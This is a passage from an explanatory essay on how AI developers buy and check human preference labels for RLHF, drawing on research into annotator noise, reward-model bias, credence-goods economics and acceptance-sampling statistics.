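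Annotators' explanations of their choices are also unreliable. In Wu's experiment, participants chose between two answers and then explained their choice on another page. In one trial in five, this page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swapped trials. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the next page instead showed a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

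Some participants may have noticed the swap without reporting it, since 40% showed some form of awareness. The page also had no side-by-side comparison to remind them what they had chosen. But their explanations for swapped answers were about the same in length and timing as those for answers they had actually chosen. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that the annotator had that reason when choosing, even if no chatbot wrote it.

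The wording of annotation guidelines can also affect agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording them reduced kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task. A buyer that changes its guidelines partway through a contract can therefore lower agreement even if annotators are just as careful.

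Annotators sometimes get hardly any instructions. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) checked the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF against 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty. When at least one principle favored an answer and none opposed it, the annotator still preferred the other answer 28.9% of the time. This doesn't establish that the annotators were careless, because GPT-4o decided what each principle favored, and the annotators never saw the principles. Anthropic had largely let them follow their own ideas of helpfulness and harm.

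Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many datasets, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 38.97% for HH-RLHF. These are not defect rates, because all such estimates depend on a reference for the correct choice, and on a matter of taste the annotator's choice may be as valid as the reference.

### What do random errors cost?

Buying more data can make up for random errors, but the amount needed rises steeply with the error rate. Suppose an annotator reverses a share n of labels at random. The net push toward the better answer falls to 1 − 2n of its original strength. On closely divided items, the data are then worth about (1 − 2n)² as many clean labels:

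| Share of labels reversed | Net push that remains | Clean labels that 10,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 80% | 6,400 |
| 20% | 60% | 3,600 |
| 30% | 40% | 1,600 |
| 40% | 20% | 400 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 |

Labels chosen at random are wrong only about half the time, while reversed labels are always wrong. A buyer whose data has 20% random labels is therefore in the 10% row and has lost about 36% of the statistical value it paid for. A developer with far more labels than it needs might not notice the loss.

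Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how noise in preference data affects the finished model. They used a large reward model to label the "true" preferences for summaries and chatbot replies, reversed a controlled share of those labels, and trained a small language model on the resulting data. They counted how often its answers beat those of the same model before this training.

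Up to 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels carried no information, it made the model worse. Errors spread evenly over the data did about as much harm as errors concentrated on close calls. The exact thresholds may not apply to a commercial model, because the experiment used a language model with only 770 million parameters and did not include differences of taste.

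Newer research also finds that reward models become less accurate as labels get noisier. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests reward models on RewardBench, a set of questions about which of two answers deserves the higher score. Models trained on the original labels were 84.3% accurate. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, 75.7% when half were, and 53.2%, close to chance, when all were. Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, may be more sensitive to label errors, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that its performance drops rapidly as more labels are reversed.

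Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with some labels reversed and found a similar tolerance, but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. However, the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers halved for the smaller model when 16% of labels were reversed, and for the larger model at 33%.

The shrinking gap is less alarming than it sounds, because the better answer still scores higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point lead means that 73% of people choose the better answer. If 20% of labels are reversed, that share falls to 64%, and the model learns a lead of only 0.57. More worryingly, Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Ordinary carelessness wouldn't reverse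 every close pair, as this test did, but the result does suggest that datasets with the same average error rate can suffer very different amounts of damage.

A buyer would find it hard to detect the 0.9-point drop by training a test reward model on a delivery. With 2,000 held-out comparisons and an accuracy of about 65%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 1.1 points, so the buyer could lose a third of the data's value without seeing an unusual result. Wu could detect 10% reversed labels by training the model several times and comparing the results with those from a clean version of the data, but a buyer rarely has a batch it knows to be clean.

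### Shared shortcuts

Collecting more data doesn't correct a mistake that annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of working conditions that push annotators' choices in the same direction and shift an even split to 53–47. With 10,000 relevant comparisons, the random error in the measured share is only half a percentage point, but the shift is still three points, and the reward model learns that shift as a real preference.

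Training can also exaggerate a modest bias in the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of four reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, the labels favored that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in structure, and models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

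The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain the jump. If structure alone accounts for a 65.5% preference, it is worth a bonus of about 0.64 points. Differences in content often outweigh this bonus among real answers, but when two answers have the same content, the bonus always determines which one scores higher. During reinforcement learning, the main model can earn the bonus on every answer by formatting it as a list.

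Jargon is a clearer example of a bad shortcut than lists, because people judging the new pairs mostly liked lists too. The training labels favored jargon only slightly, at 54.4%, yet on the new pairs the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Human annotators may not be responsible for this, since the training collection included both human and AI labels. Adding examples in which the unwanted feature loses reduced the models' overall disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

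Removing one shortcut may make another more important. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length can shift the pressure toward flattery or expressed confidence. It also cites a study in which correcting for length made reward models worse on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Biases that annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers, don't reduce agreement and may increase it. If every annotator always chose the longer answer, the agreement statistic kappa would be 1. To find these biases, a buyer has to examine which features annotators favor, for example by checking how often they choose the longer answer in each vendor's data.

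### What do developers disclose about their checks?

Early developers took different approaches. OpenAI selected annotators partly by whether they agreed with its own researchers, according to Buyl and colleagues. Anthropic hoped that a large, varied collection would be worth as much as a smaller one checked more intensively.

NVIDIA's papers give the fullest account of what a buyer does with purchased data. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that Scale AI manually reviewed each annotation in the first HelpSteer dataset at least twice, and that NVIDIA then checked the data independently. For the next HelpSteer dataset, NVIDIA wanted at least three annotators per answer instead of one, and two more when the first three disagreed strongly.

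The early labels for that successor were not very good, with an initial kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness, according to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). NVIDIA and Scale clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, kept the three most similar labels, and removed annotators whom the vendor considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706, and dropping the most disputed items raised it to 0.791. The paper doesn't separate the effect of better instructions from that of filtering. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations, so if NVIDIA paid for the rejects, each label it kept cost about twice the price of a single annotation.

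NVIDIA also compared datasets by training the same Llama 3 70B model on each and testing it on RewardBench. The model scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2, 79.1% on Open Assistant, 73.9% on HH-RLHF and 66.1% on the original HelpSteer. Both HelpSteer datasets came from Scale, yet their scores differed by 22.7 points. The newer one also had different prompts, and its answers came from stronger models, so extra checking can't explain the whole difference.

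Most commercial buying is less visible. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes weeks of calibration, discarded early batches, and a recurring pattern in which vendors did not deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Some buyers also split the work between vendors, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3.

### Does it help to give people AI tools?

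The company Skywork AI ran a more controlled test of how to check labels (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). It started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks. The same annotators checked three similar sets of existing comparisons under different conditions, and the company used each set to improve the model.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
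|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the test, the team trained a reward model on each of the three sets, and the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. Ordinary differences between sets could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided checking, but they are much less likely to explain the 3.2-point gain.

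In a related experiment, AI models checking the labels on their own added only 0.1 points. Under the full procedure, annotators had to search the web to check factual claims and have an AI run code, but they remained responsible for the decision and could not rely entirely on the AI. The experiment doesn't show how much of the full procedure's gain came from the tools rather than from stricter rules or extra time.

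The team's larger-scale results also suggest that many existing labels mark the worse response as better. The team checked 40 million comparisons, mostly public data with labels from various sources, and kept 26 million. Adding the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6.

NVIDIA prohibited annotators from using chatbots for HelpSteer3, while Skywork required them to use AI tools for some tasks. A ban keeps human judgments independent, but it may also produce worse labels on difficult coding questions. A buyer that allows AI assistance needs some evidence that annotators did more than copy the AI's answer.

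### What remains undisclosed

Few developers publish anything comparable to NVIDIA's raw kappa or Skywork's experiment. Meta disclosed using more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3, it gave only a total of 10 million samples, which also included other training examples, according to the HelpSteer2 paper. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The Claude 4 system card mentions paid contractors but gives no agreement or rejection rate for their work.

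Disclosure laws don't fill this gap. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they bought or licensed datasets and how they cleaned them. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train general-purpose models. Both laws mainly cover where data came from and what it contains. A developer can comply without reporting how many annotators judged each item, how often they agreed before filtering, how many labels it rejected, or whether anyone verified the annotators' qualifications.

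## When do sellers of credence goods deliver what they promise?

A buyer who can't learn a vendor's defect rate can still ask whether the vendor has good reason to keep it low. Economists have studied the same question for mechanics, dentists and taxi drivers, who also know more than their customers about the work they do. Dulleck and Kerschbamer combined most of the theory in one simple model, in which either of two safeguards is enough to keep sellers honest. When researchers tested the model, only one safeguard worked as predicted.

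### A model of the dishonest mechanic

A customer's car has either a minor fault or a major one, and only the mechanic can tell which. A cheap repair fixes a minor fault, and an expensive repair fixes either. The mechanic posts a price for each repair, and the customer decides whether to go in. The mechanic then diagnoses the fault, does one of the repairs and charges one of the prices. Afterwards, the customer knows only the bill and whether the car runs.

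The mechanic can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment: the car needs the expensive repair but gets the cheap one, so it still doesn't run.
- Overtreatment: the car gets the expensive repair when the cheap one would have been enough.
- Overcharging: the mechanic does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one.

Suppose both faults are equally likely and a working car is worth 10 points to the customer. The cheap repair costs the mechanic 2 points and sells for 6, while the expensive one costs 6 and sells for 8. A mechanic who cares only about money will always do the cheap repair and charge 8, for a profit of 6. The customer gets a working car only half the time and loses 3 points on average, so a customer who understands this won't go to the mechanic.

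The model has two possible safeguards, liability and verifiability. Liability means the mechanic has to fix the problem, for example because a court would otherwise make them pay for the failure. Verifiability means the customer can see and prove which repair the mechanic did, but not whether the car needed it.

| Safeguard | What the mechanic does at prices of 6 and 8 | Mechanic's average profit | Customer's average gain |
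|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always the cheap repair, billed at 8 | 6 | −3 |
| Liability | The right repair, always billed at 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Verifiability | Always the cheap repair, billed at 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Both | The right repair, billed correctly | 3 | 3 |

Liability removes undertreatment. The mechanic still overcharges for minor faults, but this only moves 2 points from the customer to the mechanic, and the car runs. Overtreatment also disappears, because billing for an expensive repair without doing it is more profitable than doing it.

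Verifiability removes overcharging, but undertreatment remains because the cheap repair earns the mechanic 4 points and the expensive one only 2. The mechanic can solve this by raising the price of the expensive repair to 10. Both repairs then earn 4 points, so the mechanic gains nothing by doing the wrong one, and the customer gains 2 points on average. At a price of 11, the mechanic would be tempted to overtreat. Customers in the model infer the mechanic's incentives from the prices, so a mechanic does best by charging the same markup on both repairs.

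In theory, either safeguard is enough. The result also requires that all customers are equally likely to have a major fault and can't take the diagnosis to another garage. Equal markups work only if customers know the mechanic's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption.

### From car repairs to comparisons

All three kinds of cheating have counterparts in feedback. Selling a careless label as careful work is undertreatment if the item needed care. Needless review, such as having five annotators answer a question that one could settle, is overtreatment. Billing generalist work as expert work is overcharging. If the generalist couldn't judge the item properly, it is also undertreatment, so the buyer overpays for a label that can damage the model.

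Markups also affect a vendor's incentives. Suppose a vendor pays a generalist $4 per comparison and a chemist $40, and charges $6 and $60 so that it keeps a third of its revenue, which is roughly Mercor's share. If the buyer can verify who did the work, the vendor earns $20 per comparison from the chemist and $2 from the generalist, so a vendor that advises on staffing has a reason to recommend chemists for everything. If the buyer can't verify it, the vendor earns most by using the generalist and charging the chemist's price of $60, for a profit of $56.

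The main difference from car repair is that the AI buyer usually decides for itself what it needs. For instance, NVIDIA specified how many people should judge each HelpSteer2 answer, so the vendor had no chance to misrepresent how many were needed. Overtreatment is then mostly the buyer's own mistake, which can be expensive. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* reports a field experiment on computer repairs in which customers who had a rough idea of what they needed, and told the shop, paid more on average than those who did not.

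The AI buyer is also worse off than the motorist, who can at least tell whether the car runs. In the economic model, undertreatment always leads to a visible failure, and liability depends on the failure being visible. Even for mechanics, liability has limits, as *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) explains. A repaired car may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason, and a long warranty gives its owner less reason to look after it. It is at least as hard to blame an AI model's disappointing performance on its labels, so a sensible vendor wouldn't accept liability for that performance, though it might accept liability for errors that the buyer finds by relabeling a sample.

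### The laboratory test

Dulleck and colleagues tested the model on 936 students, using the costs and values in the example above. Each group had four buyers and four sellers, who traded for 16 rounds and earned an average of about €14. Sellers could choose their own prices, and anyone who didn't trade in a round received 1.6 points. The researchers tested every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition, which made 16 versions of the market.

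In the four basic versions, a computer matched each buyer with one anonymous seller per round. The theory predicted no trade without safeguards and perfectly efficient trade with either one.

| | No safeguard | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
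| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Buyers' average earnings, in points | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Liability had nearly all the effects the theory predicted, while verifiability alone had almost none. Without liability, buyers earned less than the 1.6 points they would have received for not trading. They learned this slowly, still trading 32% of the time in the round after a seller undertreated them, compared with 57% after satisfactory service.

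Verifiability failed partly because only about 4% of sellers' price offers had equal markups, meaning the same profit on both services. Sellers preferred prices such as 6 and 8, which look fair because they would split the gains equally if everyone were honest, but which make the cheap service more profitable. Even equal markups didn't guarantee honesty. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 points from either service, but a buyer with a minor problem gains 6 points from the cheap service and only 2 from the expensive one. In 38% of such cases, sellers provided the expensive service. They may have disliked seeing the buyer earn three times as much as they did, and they could prevent it without earning less themselves.

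In the market without safeguards, a little over a quarter of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds, and about as many always provided the cheap one.

Verification should help buyers of feedback more than it helped buyers in the experiment, who could tell which service they had received but not which one they needed. A developer that has ordered a chemist's judgment knows what it needs, so proof that a generalist made the choice would show that the seller broke the contract. The result for liability is harder to apply to feedback, because the experiment's software prevented sellers from undertreating anyone. A contract can't prevent a seller from delivering an inadequate label, and the buyer has to find and prove the failure before it can get compensation.

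The other versions of the market tested reputation and competition. When buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, but had no safeguards, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%, so buyers had become more trusting without getting better service. When buyers could instead choose among the four sellers, trade rose to 73% and the average price paid fell from 7.1 to 5.4 points. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

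Verifiability became more useful when the researchers added both reputation and competition. The market then achieved 46% of the possible gains, compared with 16% under verifiability alone, and undertreatment fell from 60% to 36%. This version is probably the closest to the situation of a developer that uses several vendors, remembers how each performed and can inspect records of their work. However, this version still did much worse than any version with liability.

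### Taxis, computers and teeth

Students playing for €14 may not behave like professionals, but researchers have found plenty of cheating in real markets too. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) used undercover passengers to study taxi rides in Athens. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review, about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour, and 11% charged more than the correct fare for the distance. Passengers who seemed not to know the route got longer detours, and those who seemed not to know the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill.

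Drivers therefore cheated more where the passenger seemed less able to notice. Similarly, if a buyer of labeled data checks that every field is complete and every batch is on time, a vendor that wants to save money can meet both requirements and still cut spending by using less qualified annotators.

Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter returned to Athens for *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, which involved 400 taxi rides, according to Riley's 2017 review, *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers*. Drivers overcharged 37% of the passengers who mentioned that their employer would pay, compared with 20% of the others. The review also covers an experiment with Austrian computer repair shops, which found an even larger effect. The average repair bill was about €70, and it rose by more than 80% when the shop knew that an insurer would pay. The staff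 who manage a labeling contract are also spending somebody else's money, often with a deadline in a few weeks, and the vendor almost certainly notices.

In Switzerland, a patient with healthy teeth visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them (28%) recommended treatment. When the patient mentioned having posted an X-ray online and expecting a second opinion, 27% recommended treatment, compared with 29% otherwise. Dentists may have thought a second opinion was unlikely to harm them, since they could defend a needless filling as professional judgment. A vendor can defend a doubtful preference label in the same way.

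### Reputation as a stream of future profit

The prospect of repeat business gives vendors a reason to protect their reputations. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this is enough to keep sellers honest. In their model, sellers place no value on honesty and no court enforces contracts. A seller who cheats saves money once, but every buyer finds out by the next period and never buys from that seller again. The seller stays honest only if the future profit from honesty is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

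If competition pushes the price down to the cost of honest production, the seller has no future profit to lose by cheating. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". The premium should attract new sellers until the extra profit disappears, but Klein and Leffler argue that sellers compete by spending it on things they can't resell, such as advertising, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. These investments act as collateral because they lose their value if customers leave.

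To apply the argument to a labeling contract, suppose an honest vendor makes $50,000 on a six-week contract worth $500,000, but could save $200,000 by replacing experts with generalists. Suppose also that a satisfied buyer has an 80% chance of ordering again after each contract. An honest vendor can then expect four more contracts on average (0.8 / 0.2), worth $200,000 in profit, which is just enough to keep it honest.

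The calculation assumes that the buyer discovers the cheating before ordering again. Late or uncertain discovery raises the profit required:

| When the buyer finds out | Profit per contract needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| Always, before the next contract | $50,000 |
| Always, but only after two contracts | $112,500 |
| Always, but only after three contracts | about $190,600 |
| One time in four, before the next contract | $200,000 |
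| Never | No profit is enough |

With costs of $450,000, a profit of $200,000 means a price of $650,000. The buyer would pay 30% more for the same labels because it catches cheating only one time in four. Spending some of that money on better checks may be cheaper.

A high price alone doesn't show that a vendor is honest. A vendor that never gets caught can charge the premium and still cheat, and Klein and Leffler point out that a high price may mean the seller is inefficient.

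### Does reputation work when buyers find out late or never?

The evidence on reputation is mixed, and the results seem to depend on what buyers can observe. Dulleck and colleagues found that reputation had much weaker effects than in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers always noticed bad quality. Dulleck's group suggests that a good reputation is worth less when cheating can go undetected.

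In a study of car repair described by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, the economist Schneider visited garages undercover, telling some that he was new in town and looking for a regular mechanic, and others that he was about to leave. The prospect of repeat business made no detectable difference to the repairs, but it lowered the average diagnosis fee by about 37%. The mechanics seem to have competed for his loyalty on the fee, which he could easily judge. A vendor hoping for another contract might likewise offer discounts, fast delivery and friendly account managers without improving the labels.

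Newer evidence suggests that reputation helps. *The Value of Rating Systems in Credence Goods Markets* (Angerer, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues, 2025) tested a public five-star rating system in a laboratory market. The ratings significantly improved outcomes and worked about as well as buyers' personal experience with a seller, but having both was no better than having one. In the computer repair experiment, online ratings also helped customers find shops that did adequate work at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filter out untrustworthy reviews.

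Ratings help when customers notice at least some failures. Somebody whose laptop still doesn't start after a repair can warn the next customer, but a developer that never discovers that the vendor's "chemists" were generalists would rate the vendor highly. Reputation therefore can't replace a buyer's own checks, but it can make them more powerful, because a vendor caught once can lose many future contracts.

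The prospect of future business also works badly as an incentive near the end of a relationship. If both sides know which contract is the last, the vendor has no future business to protect and will cheat on it. The buyer expects this and won't pay for high quality, which removes the vendor's reward for honesty on the previous contract. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier contract, back to the first. Klein and Leffler note that uncertainty about the end date prevents this. A buyer who plans to leave a vendor, or to replace human labels with AI ones, therefore has a reason not to announce the date too early.

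### What do a few large buyers change?

Eight customers account for most of the spending on labeling, so each matters far more to a vendor than one motorist does to a garage. A large developer can punish a dishonest vendor by taking its own business away, even if nobody else hears about the cheating. If all eight customers heard, a vendor in the example above with eight equal customers would risk eight times as much future profit by cheating one of them, so $6,250 per contract would be enough to keep it honest. But developers compete with each other and keep their training methods secret, and they have little reason to share what they learn about vendors.

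A large developer can also learn more about its vendors by pooling its checks on thousands of labels and comparing several vendors on the same work.

However, developers sometimes leave vendors for reasons unrelated to quality, as some may have left Scale AI after Meta's investment. This makes honesty less valuable to vendors. If such risks reduce the chance of another order from 80% to 60%, the vendor can expect only 1.5 more contracts, and the profit needed to keep it honest rises from $50,000 to about $133,000. By contrast, Klein and Leffler show that a seller needs a smaller premium now if it expects more business later, as a fast-growing vendor such as Mercor might.

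Large buyers can also bargain prices down, but this may be self-defeating. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory study in which sellers undertreated and overcharged more often when they competed on price than when prices were fixed, apparently because low prices left them less to lose. In Germany, however, car repair shops with more competitors nearby were less likely to cheat. Competition probably reduces cheating when customers can compare the quality of the work, but increases it when they can compare only the price.

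Even a vendor with a strong incentive to be honest has to get careful work from its annotators, who have much less at stake than the vendor does. An annotator hired for a six-week project may not expect further work, so the threat of losing it is a weak deterrent. Klein and Leffler also assume that a seller caught cheating can't return under a new name, but an annotator can sometimes do so with a VPN or a rented account.

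## How many labels must a buyer check to reject a bad lot?

A vendor has reason to fear losing a customer over bad work only if the customer can detect it, but rechecking every label is too expensive. Manufacturers face the same problem with the parts they buy, and many use acceptance sampling, in which they inspect a random sample from each lot and use the results to accept or reject the whole lot. The required sample size is easiest to calculate if an expert inspector can always recognize a defect. This is roughly true when inspecting bolts for cracks, but often untrue when checking labels that compare responses.

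### From bullets to data records

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s. The US military adopted it during the Second World War to test bullets, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook by the US standards institute NIST. Testing a bullet destroys it, so the military could test only a sample.

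The military's sampling tables became a standard that civilian industry used worldwide. The Army stopped supporting it in 1995, and the main international successor is ISO 2859-1, whose third edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), came out in January. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) already listed "data or records" among the things one could inspect, a category that can include labels. But Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, believed they were the first to study acceptance sampling for annotated data.

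### A lot of 10,000 comparisons

A basic sampling plan sets two numbers, n and c. The buyer draws n items at random and accepts the lot if at most c are defective. To find n and c in the ISO tables, the buyer needs the lot size and an acceptable quality level (AQL), the highest average defect rate that the buyer considers satisfactory. For a lot of 10,000 and an AQL of 1%, QCADVISOR's (2023) copy of the tables gives n = 200 and c = 5 at the usual inspection level, so the buyer rejects the lot if six or more of the 200 items are defective.

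If a share p of the vendor's labels is defective, the chance that the lot passes is

P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to i = c

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. For this plan, the formula gives:

| Defect rate | Defective labels in the lot | Expected in the sample | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 98% |
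| 2% | 200 | 4 | 79% |
| 3% | 300 | 6 | 44% |
| 4% | 400 | 8 | 19% |
| 5% | 500 | 10 | 6% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The seller's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a lot whose defect rate equals the AQL. In this plan it is about 2%. The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot with a higher defect rate that the buyer considers unacceptable. If that rate is 5%, the buyer's risk is 6%. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives customary values of 5% for the seller's risk and 10% for the buyer's.

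The 2% row should worry a buyer because a vendor with twice the agreed defect rate gets each lot through about four times in five, and has a 24% chance of getting six weekly lots through in a row. This is easy to miss because people often describe the AQL as a ceiling. ANSI's *ISO 2859-1:2026*, an article from the American standards body, explains an AQL of 1% as allowing no more than one defective item per 100 in the lot. But the 1963 military standard warns that the AQL alone doesn't describe the buyer's protection on any individual lot. A buyer should first choose the defect rate it can't tolerate, then look for a plan that rejects lots with that rate.

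The buyer allows five defects, even though a 1% lot should have only two in the sample on average, because a limit of two would reject 32% of lots by chance from a vendor that delivered exactly what it promised. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), a paper on auctions for data, compares a rule that accepts data if its measured quality is at least as good as the seller promised with one that also allows for sampling error. The allowance makes it less likely that an honest seller's data is rejected, but more likely that data slightly worse than promised is accepted.

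The required sample size depends little on the size of the lot. The Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) prescribes the same first sample of 34 items for a lot of 401 as for a lot of 10,000. The ISO sample grows slowly, from 200 for 10,000 labels to 500 for 100,000, so inspecting bigger lots costs less per label. But ISO intends its tables for lots from one producer using one process. If 100 annotators produce 100 labels each and one of them clicks at random throughout, the defect rate is 1%, and the lot will almost certainly pass with all of that person's work in it.

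The sample also gives only a rough estimate of the defect rate. Five defects in 200 checks are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 6%. NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for deciding whether to accept a lot. A buyer that wants a precise defect rate to publish or negotiate over has to check more labels.

### The zero-defect rule

A simpler plan is to reject the lot if the sample contains any defect at all. The chance that n random labels are all good is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% sure of catching a lot with defect rate p, the buyer needs to make this chance no more than 5%:

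(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Defect rate to catch | Checks needed | Expert time at ten minutes a check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

As a rule of thumb, the number of labels to check is three divided by the defect rate. This assumes that the sample is a small part of the lot. For a lot of 10,000 with only ten defects, the rule gives 3,000 checks, but about 2,590 would be enough, which is still roughly a quarter of the lot.

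The 59-check plan catches lots with 5% defects about as reliably as the 200-check plan, with less than a third of the checks. But it passes a lot with 1% defects, which the buyer had agreed to consider satisfactory, only 55% of the time. A vendor facing those odds will either charge more or refuse the contract.

The zero-defect rule makes more sense for errors that are serious even when they are rare. The 1963 military standard lets the buyer set different levels for different kinds of defect, and reject a lot immediately over a single "critical" defect, one likely to endanger somebody. A buyer of comparisons might tolerate some carelessness about prose style but reject a lot over one label that favors a dangerous drug dose. The standard also provides that an AQL doesn't entitle the supplier to knowingly deliver defective units. A labeling contract would benefit from a similar clause, because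 a vendor might otherwise treat a 1% allowance as permission to copy 100 labels from a chatbot.

People often read too much into a small sample with no errors. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a set of cybersecurity tasks used to test AI. Two rounds of AI review had agreed on about 1,400 tasks, and human reviewers rechecked 90 of these without seeing the earlier verdicts. They found no errors in the 40 that the AI reviews had cleared. By the formula above, 40 checks with no errors can't rule out an error rate of 7%. The paper itself warns that groups with no observed errors may still contain some.

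The same audit deliberately oversampled suspicious groups of tasks, as a buyer might do with labels completed in four seconds. The results then need to be weighted by group to estimate the overall error rate. Reviewers found two errors in 90 tasks, or 2.2%, but both were in an oversampled group, so the paper's weighted estimate for all 1,400 tasks was only 0.85%.

### Inspectors who make mistakes

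If an inspector recognizes only half of the defects, a lot with 1% defects looks like a lot with 0.5%. The buyer then needs 598 checks (ln(0.05) / ln(0.995)) instead of 299. In general, the buyer needs about 3 / (s × p) checks, where s is the share of defects that the inspector recognizes and p is the lot's defect rate.

False alarms can do even more damage. If the inspector recognizes a share s of defects and wrongly flags a share f of good labels, the apparent defect rate is

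apparent rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

An inspector who catches every defect but also flags 2% of good labels will make a lot with 1% defects appear to have 2.98%. The lot's chance of passing the 200-check plan then falls from 98% to 45%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of online content, also finds that false alarms are the main source of error when the thing being counted is rare.

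A buyer that knows s and f can solve the equation for p. The buyer could estimate s and f by mixing known good and bad labels into the inspector's work. But the test labels have to resemble the delivered ones. If the inspector makes most mistakes on hard comparisons and the test uses easy ones, the correction will be wrong.

### Stopping early

Much of the checking in a fixed plan is unnecessary for deciding whether to accept a lot. If the first ten labels in a sample of 200 include six defects, the buyer can reject the lot without checking the other 190.

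Double sampling can reduce the number of checks by deciding some lots on a smaller first sample. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two plans for a lot of 1,000 that accept most lots with 1% defects and reject most with 5%. The single plan always checks 134 items. The double plan checks 88, accepts the lot if it finds no more than one defect, rejects it if it finds four or more, and otherwise checks another 88. For lots with 1% defects, the double plan averages about 106 checks.

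The statistician Abraham Wald took the idea further in the 1940s with a test that can stop after any item. Suppose the buyer wants to distinguish a 1% lot from a 5% lot, with a seller's risk of 5% and a buyer's risk of 10%. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each label:

- A defect is five times as likely in the 5% lot, so it multiplies the ratio by 5.
- A good label is slightly less likely in the 5% lot, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96.

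The buyer rejects the lot when the ratio reaches 18 (0.90 / 0.05) and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.105 (0.10 / 0.95). If the buyer finds no defects, they accept the lot after 55 labels. Each defect delays acceptance by about 40 labels, and the buyer rejects the lot if two of the first nine labels are defective.

By Wald's approximation, this test needs an average of about 81 checks for a lot with 1% defects and 58 for a lot with 5%, compared with 134 for the single plan. It takes longest when the defect rate is between these two, averaging about 98 checks at 2.5%. Some tests could run much longer than average, so the buyer needs to set a maximum number of checks.

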